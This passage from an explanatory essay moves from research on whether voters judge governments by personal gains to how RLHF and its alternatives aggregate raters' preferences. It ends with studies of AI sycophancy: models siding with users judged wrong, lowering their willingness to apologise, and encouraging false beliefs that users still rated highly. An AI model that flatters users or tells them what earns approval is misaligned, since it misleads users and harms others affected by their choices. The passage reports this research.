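Dausgaard found that support for the government responded no more to the £300 than to the £1,400. People responded to the total, and policy had no extra effect in any group, including people with a strong interest in politics. Gains and losses from policy also had less than a third of the effect that other changes had on how well people said they were managing financially. Even the response to the total was tiny, with an extra £1,000 a month raising the probability of supporting the governing party by about 0.15 percentage points.

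Someone who votes on their total income change will reward a government whose tax and benefit changes helped them, or punish one whose changes hurt them, 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Suppose those changes benefit 60% of voters, and each voter has a 58% chance of judging them correctly. The government can expect 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 51.6% of the vote, so a 20-point lead of winners over losers becomes a lead of about 3 points in votes. In a large electorate, that could still be enough to produce the right result if the other income changes were independent across voters. But wages rise and fall together, so a slump would push many people's votes the wrong way at once.

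The 58% covers only taxes and benefits. If a government's trade policy creates jobs, the model does not count the resulting wages as an effect of policy, though a voter who credits the government for them may be right. Dausgaard left such effects out because nobody can trace them reliably to individual households. That is also a good reason to doubt that households can tell how much these policies affect their own incomes.

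The two British studies have conflicting findings on benefits. Dausgaard checked whether people respond more to changes in benefits than to changes in wages, whatever the cause, and found no consistent difference. The studies cover different periods and governments, and they also use different measures. Tilley and colleagues studied people who named benefits as the reason for a change in their finances, and who had therefore noticed the change in benefits. People may well hold governments responsible for the benefit changes they notice, and miss most of the others.

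People who fail to notice a change in the economy may still be able to reason about causes. In *Dimensions of Economic Voting*, Christensen, Persson and Schwenk (2024) described hypothetical changes in growth, unemployment, inflation and share prices to people in Germany, Sweden and the United States. Respondents could work out that these changes would affect their own finances, the country and particular social groups differently. Outside the study, voters have to notice such changes for themselves.

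### A promise and a prize

Two natural experiments separate the effects of policy from those of luck more cleanly than any survey question can. In one, a party told a group of voters in advance how its policies would affect them. In the other, chance made some people richer, and the government had no influence over who gained.

In the 1994 election, the Swedish Social Democrats proposed abolishing an allowance for parents of young children, worth about €220 a month, and reducing parental leave pay. In 1998 they surprised voters by promising to cap childcare fees, which would save a typical family with two children in care about €113 a month. *Selfish and Prospective* (Elinder, Jordahl and Poutvaara, 2008) compares parents of children aged 0 to 4 with parents of children aged 6 to 11, who had little to gain or lose. Both groups lived through the same recessions and scandals, so anything common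 to all voters cancels out of the comparison.

| Election | What had happened | Change in the left's vote among parents of young children, relative to the other parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Social Democrats proposed cuts | −12.6 points |
| 1998 | Cuts in force, fee cap promised | +13.5 points |
| 2002 | Fee cap in force | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

The two groups had voted alike in the elections before 1994. Parents then turned against the party when it proposed to take money from them and came back when it promised them money. They did not reward it again once the cap took effect. Elinder and colleagues conclude that these voters based their votes on what the party said it would do.

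The sample was small, with about a thousand parents in each comparison, so the direction of the responses is more reliable than their size. The true responses in 1994 and 1998 could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 points. The finding also doesn't fit well with the later tax records. The Alliance had campaigned on its tax cut in 2006, so forward-looking voters should have rewarded it then, not in 2010. Perhaps some voters respond to promises and others to results.

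A party's promise removes most of the difficulty of linking a personal gain to its cause. If a party promises to cut childcare fees by €113, a parent knows which policy would produce the saving and how large it would be, and doesn't have to work this out from a year of bank statements. The parent can still be wrong about whether the party will keep its promise.

The Spanish Christmas lottery makes people richer by pure chance. Shops and clubs sell many shares of each ticket number, and neighbours and colleagues tend to buy the same number, so the largest prizes make many people in one place richer on the same day. Manuel Bagues and Berta Esteve-Volart found in *Politicians' Luck of the Draw* (2016) that the governing party received significantly more votes in provinces that had won.

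This partly answers Kiewiet and Rivers's question about the inheritance. People in the winning provinces were better off and could have reported that accurately, but their reports would have been useless for judging the government. Bagues and Esteve-Volart suggest that happier voters may be more lenient, or that people who are doing well may prefer to leave things as they are. Neither explanation requires voters to believe that the government caused their win. Winners also spend prize money locally, so some of the extra votes may have come from shopkeepers who wrongly credited the government when their business improved.

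### Oil, football and sharks

Like luck, other events outside a government's control might win votes. Justin Wolfers found in *Are Voters Rational?* (2002) that oil-producing American states tend to re-elect their governors when the world oil price rises and vote them out when it falls, though governors don't set that price. This is a smaller-scale version of Kramer's recession, and the voters are at least responding to a real change in their prosperity.

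Researchers have also studied whether events with no economic importance affect voters. In *Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Evaluations of Government Performance* (2010), Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that when a local college football team won in the ten days before an election, the party in office gained about 1.6 percentage points in the team's home county. In a survey of basketball fans during a tournament, they also found that unexpected wins raised approval of the president. The effect disappeared when they told fans the scores first, perhaps because fans who remembered why they were in a good mood stopped crediting the president for it.

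Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes re-examined the football result in 2015 and concluded that it was probably due to chance. If wins put voters in a generous mood, the effect should be strongest where people care most about college football, but they found it was stronger where people cared less. It was just as strong in other parts of the state, and games in the far more popular professional league had no effect. When different parties held different offices in the same county and year, a win did not help both. Further papers in 2023 continued the argument, and Dausgaard cites them among the reasons to be cautious about such findings.

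There is a similar dispute about shark attacks. Four swimmers died off the New Jersey coast in July 1916, and the beach resorts lost much of their summer trade. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the beach counties that November, and argued that voters punish governments blindly for any misfortune. Fowler and Andrew Hall examined fatal shark attacks and presidential elections across more than a century and found no systematic effect. They also showed that the New Jersey estimate depended a good deal on the choice of counties and comparison years. Achen and Bartels stood by their result.

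The football and shark findings are too fragile to support a general claim that voters are irrational. The lottery and oil results are harder to dismiss, and they concern events that changed how well off people were. The evidence therefore fits the view that people notice real changes in their own circumstances but are not very careful about identifying what caused them.

### Judging a whole term by its final year

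A government's effects also accumulate over time, and voters may not count all of them fully. Suppose one government adds three units of well-being per person in each of its first three years and takes one away in its fourth, for a total of eight. Another has no effect for three years and adds three units in its fourth, for a total of three. If voters give the last year half the weight and divide the rest equally among the other years, the first government scores 1.0 and the second 1.5. They prefer the second government, which did less than half as much good, even though they remember correctly how each year felt.

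In an experiment, Healy and colleagues showed about 2,000 Swedes graphs of income growth over a government's four years and asked how good the economy had been. Growth in the final year had by far the largest effect on their answers, as it had in an earlier American experiment by Healy and Gabriel Lenz. The Swedish respondents didn't have to remember the earlier years, because the graphs showed all four.

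Healy and Lenz traced the habit partly to the form of the information. People want to judge the whole term, but yearly growth rates are hard to add up, so they rely on the latest one. When Healy and Lenz gave them total growth over the term instead, the bias largely went away. In an experiment published in 2012, Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Lenz paid participants through an imaginary official whom they could later keep or replace. Participants gave too much weight to recent payments when they knew a decision was near. The result of an unrelated lottery also affected their choice, much as it seems to have done with the Spanish voters.

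The Swedish tax records show no such bias in how people responded to their own incomes, since the first year counted most. So the same population can overrate the final year on a graph and still remember a tax cut for four years. One election isn't enough to tell whether this is because living through a change leaves a more lasting impression than reading about one, or because publicity kept the tax cut in people's minds.

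An organiser can at least ask people how the road affected them in each year separately, and have someone else add up the answers. If asked only "Has the road made your life better or worse?", people may answer based on last week's traffic.

### Life satisfaction and votes

Votes seem to track other parts of well-being besides income. George Ward's *Happiness and Voting* (2020) compared election results in European countries since the 1970s with surveys of life satisfaction. Average life satisfaction explained more of the variation in the governing parties' vote than growth, unemployment or inflation did. *Happy Voters* (2017), by Federica Liberini, Michela Redoano and Eugenio Proto, found a similar pattern among individuals in the same British survey that Tilley and colleagues used. People who were satisfied with their lives were more likely to support the party in power, even after allowing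 for their political leanings.

At first sight, this supports using votes to measure welfare, because a vote for the government apparently tells us something about how the voter's life is going as a whole, which income statistics miss.

But Liberini and colleagues also found that people whose husband or wife had died became less satisfied with their lives and less supportive of the governing party. They were right that their lives had become worse, but in almost every case the government had nothing to do with it. The Spanish lottery showed the same pattern for gains. The finding also weakens the more hopeful reading of Ward's result, since life satisfaction could predict votes well even if governments had no influence on it.

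Causation may also run the other way. American surveys around the 2024 election suggest that having their party in power tends to make people happier. Life satisfaction would then predict support for the government without being a reason for it.

### From votes to welfare

Most of this research examines how people vote, not how policies affect them. Even if pocketbook voting is strong, a council can't infer the effect of its policies from an election result. Nor does weak pocketbook voting show that people misjudge their own situation, since they may know very well how they are doing and vote on something else. Kinder and Kiewiet's unemployed voters did not punish the president's party, but a survey of their well-being would have recorded their loss.

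So it makes sense for people to report how their lives are going and for an analyst to work out the policy's effect by comparing groups, as Elinder and colleagues did with votes. To study a bypass, the analyst would also survey people in a similar place without a new road.

Suppose that in a city with the same proportions as the town in the opening example, the bypass adds 0.2 units per head, the factory closure takes away 0.6, and residents report an average change of −0.4. In a similar city that lost a branch of the same factory but built no road, the average is −0.6. The difference, +0.2, is the effect of the bypass, and calculating it doesn't require residents of either city to say what caused their gains or losses.

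The comparison needs a lot of people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of two units, and 500 people answer in each city, the difference has a standard error of 0.13, so an effect of 0.2 could be chance. With 2,000 in each city, the standard error is 0.06. Asking residents directly how the road affected them takes far fewer answers, because their replies leave out most of the variation caused by births, deaths and promotions. But the answers depend on residents' beliefs about the cause, and if a local newspaper has spent the year blaming the bypass for the factory's closure, those beliefs may all be wrong in the same way. An organiser who can afford it should ask both questions and look into any large difference between the two results.

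Researchers studying a national policy have no otherwise identical country without it to compare, so they usually compare groups within the population, like the two sets of Swedish parents. Such comparisons miss whatever affects both groups equally. Suppose a childcare scheme gives each of ten families nine units of well-being, and the taxes that fund it reduce the well-being of each of a hundred households, including those ten, by one unit. The families end up eight units ahead and everyone else one unit behind, a difference of nine. An analyst who multiplied that difference by ten families would report a gain of 90 units. That figure leaves out the 100 units lost to taxes, so the scheme actually lowered total welfare by 10 units.

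## How AI training combines the preferences of many raters

A council can ask residents how much they gained or lost from a new road. AI developers usually ask people the easier question of which of two responses they prefer. They then train a single AI model on large numbers of these choices from many people. Like a yes-or-no vote, each choice shows which option a person prefers but not how much better it is for them. How well the trained model serves its users on average therefore depends on how the training combines the choices.

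The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. According to *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Christiano and colleagues proposed it in 2017 and Ziegler and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2019. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, the method works roughly as follows:

1. The AI model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person, known as a rater, picks the better one.
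2. The developer fits a second model, the *reward model*, which gives every response a score. Fitting adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. The developer trains the AI model to produce responses with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the model it started as.

The second step treats all the choices as if they came from one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain the pooled choices but may match nobody's. They show that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the question of whether developers should aim for the average utility of all users, the utility of a group, or a different model for each person when raters disagree.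 Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's case for adding up utilities would naturally aim for the average, which is also what Gölz and colleagues study.

### How choices reflect the strength of a preference

The reward model relies on an assumption about how people choose, known as the Bradley-Terry model. If a person's utilities for responses x and y are u(x) and u(y), then

**probability of choosing x over y = 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).**

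The probability that a person chooses one response over another is a logistic function of β times the difference in utility between them. β measures how reliably people choose the response that is better for them. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost never choose the worse response. Gölz and colleagues put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. With a β of 5, people choose the better response 62% of the time when its utility is 0.1 higher, 88% when it is 0.4 higher, and 98% when it is 0.8 higher.

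People choose less consistently when the difference is small, so their choices contain some information about how much they care. But the information fades as the difference grows. Doubling a gain from 0.4 to 0.8 adds only ten percentage points to the probability of choosing the response.

Suppose an AI model can answer a common question in two ways. Response A gives 60% of users a gain of 0.4 over response B, and response B gives the other 40% a gain of 0.8 over A. If everyone gets nothing from the response they like less, A has an average utility of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and B has 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. B is better by 0.08. But with a β of 5, the share of comparisons that A wins is

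0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536,

or about 54%. The reward model gives A the higher score, because it is fitted to the pooled choices and A wins more of them.

Less reliable raters would have produced a better result. If β were 1, A would win only 48% of comparisons and B would get the higher score. A gets the higher score once β exceeds about 3.3. If everyone always chose the response that was better for them, A would win 60% of comparisons, as in a plain majority vote.

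This happens because the logistic curve is nearly straight when β is small. If it were exactly straight, a person's chance of choosing a response would rise in proportion to their gain, and pooling the choices would have the same effect as the weighted majority rule. People with twice as much at stake would, on average, add twice as much to the winning margin. With a larger β, the curve flattens out for strong preferences, so they count for less than they should.

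*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a more extreme example, on a scale where utilities have no upper limit and β is 1. Suppose 70% of users gain one unit from a response and 30% lose a much larger amount. RLHF would favour the response however large the loss is, because the 70% choose it 73% of the time, and their choices alone win it just over 51% of all comparisons (0.7 × 0.73).

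Aouad and colleagues also work out how much weight RLHF gives to each user's preferences when the differences between the compared responses follow a bell curve. The weight is proportional to the average variance of the user's choices, which is p(1 − p) for someone who picks a response with probability p. This variance is 0.25 for an undecided user (p = 0.5) and about 0.01 for a user who picks the same response 99% of the time. RLHF therefore gives the least weight to the people with the strongest preferences, whereas an estimate of welfare should give them the most.

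### Why pooling ranks responses by their share of wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that, when there are more than two responses, the reward model ranks them by their *Borda score*, the share of its comparisons that a response wins. The score is named after the Borda rule for elections, and as with that rule, the option with the highest score may not have the highest average utility.

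When the developer finds the best-fitting scores, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all responses face the same mix of opponents, a response with a larger share of wins needs a higher score to match it, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by share of wins.

Unlike its average utility, a response's share of wins depends on the responses it is compared with. Suppose there are three responses, P, Q and R, and β is again 5. For 95% of users, R is worth 1, P is worth 0.2 and Q is worth 0. For the other 5%, Q is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. P has an average utility of 0.19 and Q only 0.05, and P wins 69% of direct comparisons between them. But Q beats R 5.6% of the time and P beats R only 4.2% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers Q to R. If R appears in comparisons 50 times as often as P or Q, these rare wins against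 R give Q a higher score than P.

This does no harm if the AI model can learn to give response R, which has the highest score of all. But suppose the original model almost never produces R, and the penalty keeps it from changing enough to do so. Training then favours Q over P, even though Q is worth about a quarter as much to the average user. The example simplifies one that Gölz and colleagues use to show how badly RLHF can go wrong when raters mostly compare responses that the AI model rarely gives.

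Public rankings of AI models can have the same weakness. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the pooled choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that the highest-ranked model may not be the most useful to the average user, and that the ranking can depend heavily on which models the site pairs. The site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. These points show only that the rankings could be misleading.

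### A loss that no training method can rule out

Gölz and colleagues adapt distortion, the worst-case measure of lost welfare in voting, to AI training. They compare the average utility of the trained model with the highest average utility that any model could achieve without moving further from the original one. The distortion of a training method is the largest this ratio can be for any population of users, even with unlimited comparisons. They prove that if each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

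**(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),**

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

The proof describes a population whose choices hide the best response. Suppose there are very many responses, and one of them, S, is worth 1 to about a fifth of users, who get nothing from any other. To everyone else, S is worth nothing and each of the others is worth 0.1. With a β of 5, the first group picks S 99% of the time and the second group picks it 38% of the time. Overall, S wins

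0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 = 0.50

of its comparisons. The other responses also win half of their comparisons with each other, because each user finds them equally good. Every comparison then looks like the toss of a fair coin, so no training method can find S except by luck. Yet S has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, so the method loses more than half of the achievable welfare.

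Everyone in this example reports their own preferences honestly. The loss arises because a few people with strong preferences can produce the same pooled choices as many people with weak ones. If each person compared the same two responses many times, and their mistakes were independent, the developer could work out how much they cared from how often they chose each response. With only one comparison from each of a million people, the developer can't tell which choices came from people who cared a lot.

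The unavoidable loss depends on how much the logistic curve bends. When β is 5, the first 0.1 of extra utility raises the chance of choosing a response by 12 percentage points, while the last 0.1, from 0.9 to 1, raises it by less than half a point. The formula gives the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its average slope over the whole range. The table shows this ratio for several values of β, and the limit that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF when no penalty keeps the model close to the original.

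| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Proven limit for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The actual distortion of RLHF may be lower than the last column shows, but for large β it is at least about β, twice the best achievable. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. These are worst cases, and the most extreme rely on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the original model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, as they would if raters compared typical responses from that model.

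Even so, these guarantees are stronger than those for ordinary votes, because people's inconsistency reveals something about the strength of their preferences. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies raters who rank responses without mistakes. It assumes that each response has a list of features, such as length or politeness, and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. The best possible distortion then grows at least as fast as the square of the number of features, or as the square root of that number if the rule may use chance. It does not depend on the number of responses, which matters because a language model can produce an enormous number of them. But a useful description of a response may need thousands of features, so these guarantees are weak.

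### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't give each response a single score. It treats training as a game between two players. Each player chooses how often to give each response, and does well if raters prefer its responses to the other player's. The developer trains the AI model towards an equilibrium of this game, where neither player can do better by changing its mix of responses.

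If one response wins a majority of comparisons against every other, then in equilibrium the AI model gives that response every time, provided the penalty allows it. If there is no such response, the AI model has to choose at random among several, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* explains. For example, if three responses beat one another in a circle by equal margins, like the candidates in the French election example, the AI model gives each a third of the time.

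Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. At equilibrium, no other mix of responses that the model is allowed to use wins more than half of its comparisons against the chosen mix. This includes the mix with the highest average utility. With a β of 5, a mix with more than 2.53 times the chosen mix's average utility would win more than half, so the best mix can't be that much better. The guarantee holds whichever responses raters compare, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) confirms that it also holds for the usual form of the penalty.

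If people choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the guarantee is about 2.34. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst case, though it means the average user could get only 43% of the achievable utility.

Nash learning makes the same mistake as RLHF in the example with A and B. Response A wins 54% of comparisons, so it is the equilibrium, although B is a third better for the average user. Nash learning's advantage is that it limits how large such mistakes can be, particularly when there are many responses and raters see some pairs far more often than others.

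### Getting more out of the same comparisons

Other proposals try to come closer to average utility by adding an assumption or collecting more information. The sign estimator, from Aouad and colleagues, needs no extra data and changes only the formula that measures how well the scores fit the choices. The usual formula depends on how large each majority is, whereas the sign estimator selects the scores that most often rank the response the rater chose above the other one.

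The majority prefers the response with the higher average utility if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The reason is the same as for a vote on self-interest, which is right when the mean and median gain have the same sign. Aouad and colleagues show that RLHF can be biased even when preferences are symmetric. RLHF fits one set of scores to the sizes of many different majorities, which can put some pairs of responses in the wrong order.

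The A and B example does not meet this condition. Relative to B, A is worth +0.4 to 60% of users and −0.8 to the other 40%, so the average is −0.08. The majority's value is 0.48 above the average, and the minority's is 0.72 below it. A still wins 54% of comparisons, and the sign estimator chooses it even though B is worth more on average.

Aouad and colleagues compared the sign estimator with RLHF on 200 simulated people based on long survey interviews with Americans. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. The researchers calculated the true average preference from these estimates, used the same estimates to simulate choices, and checked how well each method recovered the average from those choices. They measured the error as an angle, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relationship. The error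 fell from 63° with RLHF to 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which a method's scores disagreed with the average preference fell from about 12% to 8%.

The simulated preferences were not symmetric, so the sign estimator can help even when its main assumption fails. It also did better than a method that sorted users into two, three or five types and fitted a reward model for each. But the preferences were a language model's guesses, and real people's preferences may differ more from one another, or in more complex ways. When Aouad and colleagues exaggerated the differences between the simulated people, the sign estimator's advantage grew.

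### Different responses for different groups

A chatbot can give different users different responses, whereas everyone in a town has to live with the same bypass. If a developer could tell the two groups of users apart, it could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%. The average utility would be 0.24 + 0.32 = 0.56, compared with 0.32 if everyone got B.

Users belong to many overlapping groups. A developer who trained a separate model for every combination of six groups might need 64 models, many with hardly any data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by keeping one mix of responses for each group and combining the mixes for users who belong to several. After each comparison, their method updates the mixes for all of that rater's groups. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives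 the whole population. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members largely agree, with almost no loss when they share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give.

The method needs only one comparison from each rater, but the developer has to know which groups the raters and the AI model's users belong to. The amount of data it needs depends little on the number of groups and much more on the size of the smallest one, because a group that makes up 1% of raters supplies only 1% of the comparisons.

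Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to generate one comparison per person, then measured how well the results served six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. For the group that fared worst, the best single mix of coffees was 1.08 times as good as what the method served. The ratio was 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving coffees at random. Nash learning did better than random choice for the population as a whole, but made several groups worse off.

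The researchers chose the groups partly by judgment, after looking at a separate sample of the ratings, so other groups might benefit less. The generated choices in this test also followed people's ratings exactly, and the theoretical guarantee does not hold under that condition. When the researchers added Bradley-Terry errors with a β of 4, a version of the group method kept the advantage, with a figure of 1.09 compared with 1.27 for Nash learning.

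### Estimating each person's preferences

The most direct repair is to find out how much each person gains from each response, then choose the response with the highest average gain. Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues do this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They describe each response by a list of features and use each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person puts on each feature. They then average the weights across people and choose the response that scores higher. In the A and B example, the estimated gain from A relative to B would be +0.4 for 60% of users and −0.8 for the rest, and the average of −0.08 would correctly favour B.

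This requires the developer to record who made each comparison and collect many comparisons from each person. It also depends on how well the estimates capture people's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices: which patient should receive a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which of two AI responses is better. The first three columns of the table show the number of comparisons per person, how often the estimates predicted choices held back for testing, and the average gap between the majority and minority shares. The last column shows how much welfare a system loses, compared with the best possible, if it follows the preference of a randomly chosen person each time.

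| Choices about | Comparisons per person | Choices predicted correctly | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by following a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 88% | 66 points | 16% |
| AI responses | 57 | 75% | 60 points | 26% |
| Donated food | 45 | 80% | 52 points | 31% |
| Self-driving cars | 69 | 60% | 41 points | 42% |

The last column matters because RLHF can behave the same way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if training and use involve the same mix of questions, a model fitted to the pooled choices has the same average effect on everyone as picking a random rater for each question and copying that rater's choice. When raters are perfectly consistent and contribute equally to every question, this is the system in the table. Their result assumes that the trained model reproduces the proportions of the raters' choices. Gölz and colleagues instead consider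 a model that moves as far as it can towards the highest-scoring response. In the A and B example, the first model would give A 54% of the time and the second would always give A, for average utilities of 0.28 and 0.24, compared with 0.32 from always giving B.

The losses were smaller where people agreed more, and none came close to the worst cases in the theory. But the figure for self-driving cars is uncertain, since the estimates predicted only 60% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also checked whether a more flexible description of people's utilities would change the results for each dataset. Using the simpler description when the flexible one was correct would reduce welfare by at most 4%.

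A more serious problem is that only the product of β and a person's gain can be inferred from their choices. Someone who gains 0.4 and chooses carefully (β = 10) makes the same choices as someone who gains 0.8 and chooses less carefully (β = 5). Treating careful people as if they had stronger preferences gives them too much weight. Asking the same question again doesn't separate β from the gain. People in the kidney study gave a different answer to 6.9% of the questions they saw twice, which could be because they were careless or because they thought the patients had similar claims. The problem resembles that of people using rating scales differently, and it also affects the distortion guarantees, which assume that everyone has the same β.

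Maximising average welfare can also leave some people badly off. Among the 2,387 people who compared AI responses, some would have been better served by random choices than by the model with the highest average welfare. RLHF and following a random person also left some people worse off than random choices would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues can set a minimum level of welfare for everyone, which has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Setting this minimum protected those people but reduced average welfare, and a small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of the reduction.

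### Raters who exaggerate

When training takes account of how strongly raters prefer a response, they can gain influence by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under RLHF with Bradley-Terry choices, a rater who wants to influence the model always benefits from appearing to have a stronger preference. Raters can do this without stating a false number, by choosing the response they prefer every time, even when they prefer it only slightly.

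In the A and B example, the 60% who prefer A would normally choose it 88% of the time. If they exaggerated by always choosing it, A's share of wins would rise from 54% to 61%. The 40% who prefer B already choose it 98% of the time, so exaggerating would gain them much less. Exaggeration therefore helps people with mild preferences most. If everyone does it, A wins 60% of comparisons and the choices no longer show how strong people's preferences are.

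Estimating each person's preferences doesn't solve this problem. If the 60% act as though A were worth 0.6 to them, their reported gains average 0.36 across all users, more than the 0.32 from B, so the developer chooses A. If someone always chooses the option they prefer, their preference could appear almost unlimited in strength.

One solution is to use only the direction of each person's preference. If the AI model follows a randomly chosen person on each question, nobody can gain by misreporting, because a person's answer matters only when the model follows it. The last column of the table shows that removing the incentive to exaggerate in this way loses between 16% and 42% of the achievable welfare. The loss could be far greater if a small group cared intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly preferred the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern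 in any of the four datasets.

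## What AI raters' own experience leaves out

The training methods compared so far pool raters' choices differently, but they all assume that raters choose the response that is better for them, apart from random mistakes, and that only the raters' welfare needs to be counted. When either assumption is false, no pooling method can correct the result, because the choices don't contain the missing information.

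Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to cancel on a friend at the last minute. A candid reply suggests that he apologise, while a flattering one tells him he did nothing wrong. The flattering reply is more pleasant to read, by one unit of well-being. If he doesn't apologise, and the quarrel lowers his well-being by three units over the next month, he ends up two units worse off than with the candid reply. His immediate approval of the flattering reply was a mistake about his own interests, and asking him again after a month could correct it.

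But suppose the quarrel lowers his welfare by only half a unit and his friend's by two. He is then right that the flattering reply was better for him, by half a unit, and he will say so however long the developer waits. The reply still lowers the two friends' combined welfare by 1.5 units, and the friend never gets to rate it.

### Flattering replies and apologies

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On questions asking for personal advice, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute.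 The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also affirmed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, self-harm and other harmful conduct.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the community. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a flattering or a critical model. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after flattering replies than after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

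| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label significantly reduced the effect of flattery on their judgment. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

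The rater is left with a distorted view of the dispute and may lose a friend, while the other party gets no apology and the conflict lasts longer. Cheng and colleagues measured the rater's beliefs and intentions, but they did not ask the other party anything or follow what happened to the relationship, so it is unknown how much these harms reduce either person's well-being.

The imagined disputes give the clearest evidence that flattery misled people, because outsiders had already judged who was at fault. In the live chats, the model received only one side's account of a real conflict. Some participants may have been in the right, and some may have had good reason not to repair the relationship. The experiments also had no neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore exist because critical replies made people more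 apologetic than they would have been without advice.

All the participants lived in the United States, and the models date from the GPT-4o generation. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has since declined across model generations but has not disappeared. Even with that decline, if people rate flattering replies higher, training on those ratings will push a model towards flattery unless something else in the training counteracts it.

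### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. These were exchanges that could lead users to form less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. A Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level.

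The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion.

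To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up in such conversations with the average for the whole sample. They also looked for signs that users later adopted a false belief or acted on the advice.

| What the conversation could distort | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
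|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Some of the people who acted had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say they regretted it. This fits the idea that people notice a mistake once they see its consequences. But the evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks, because the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice tend to give it a thumbs down. Others may have acted on similar advice, been satisfied, and never mentioned it.

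The finding about false beliefs doesn't have this problem. People who had adopted a conspiracy theory with Claude's encouragement, and seemed to have acted on it, still approved of the conversation. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on delayed ratings, because people can't report a mistake they haven't recognised.

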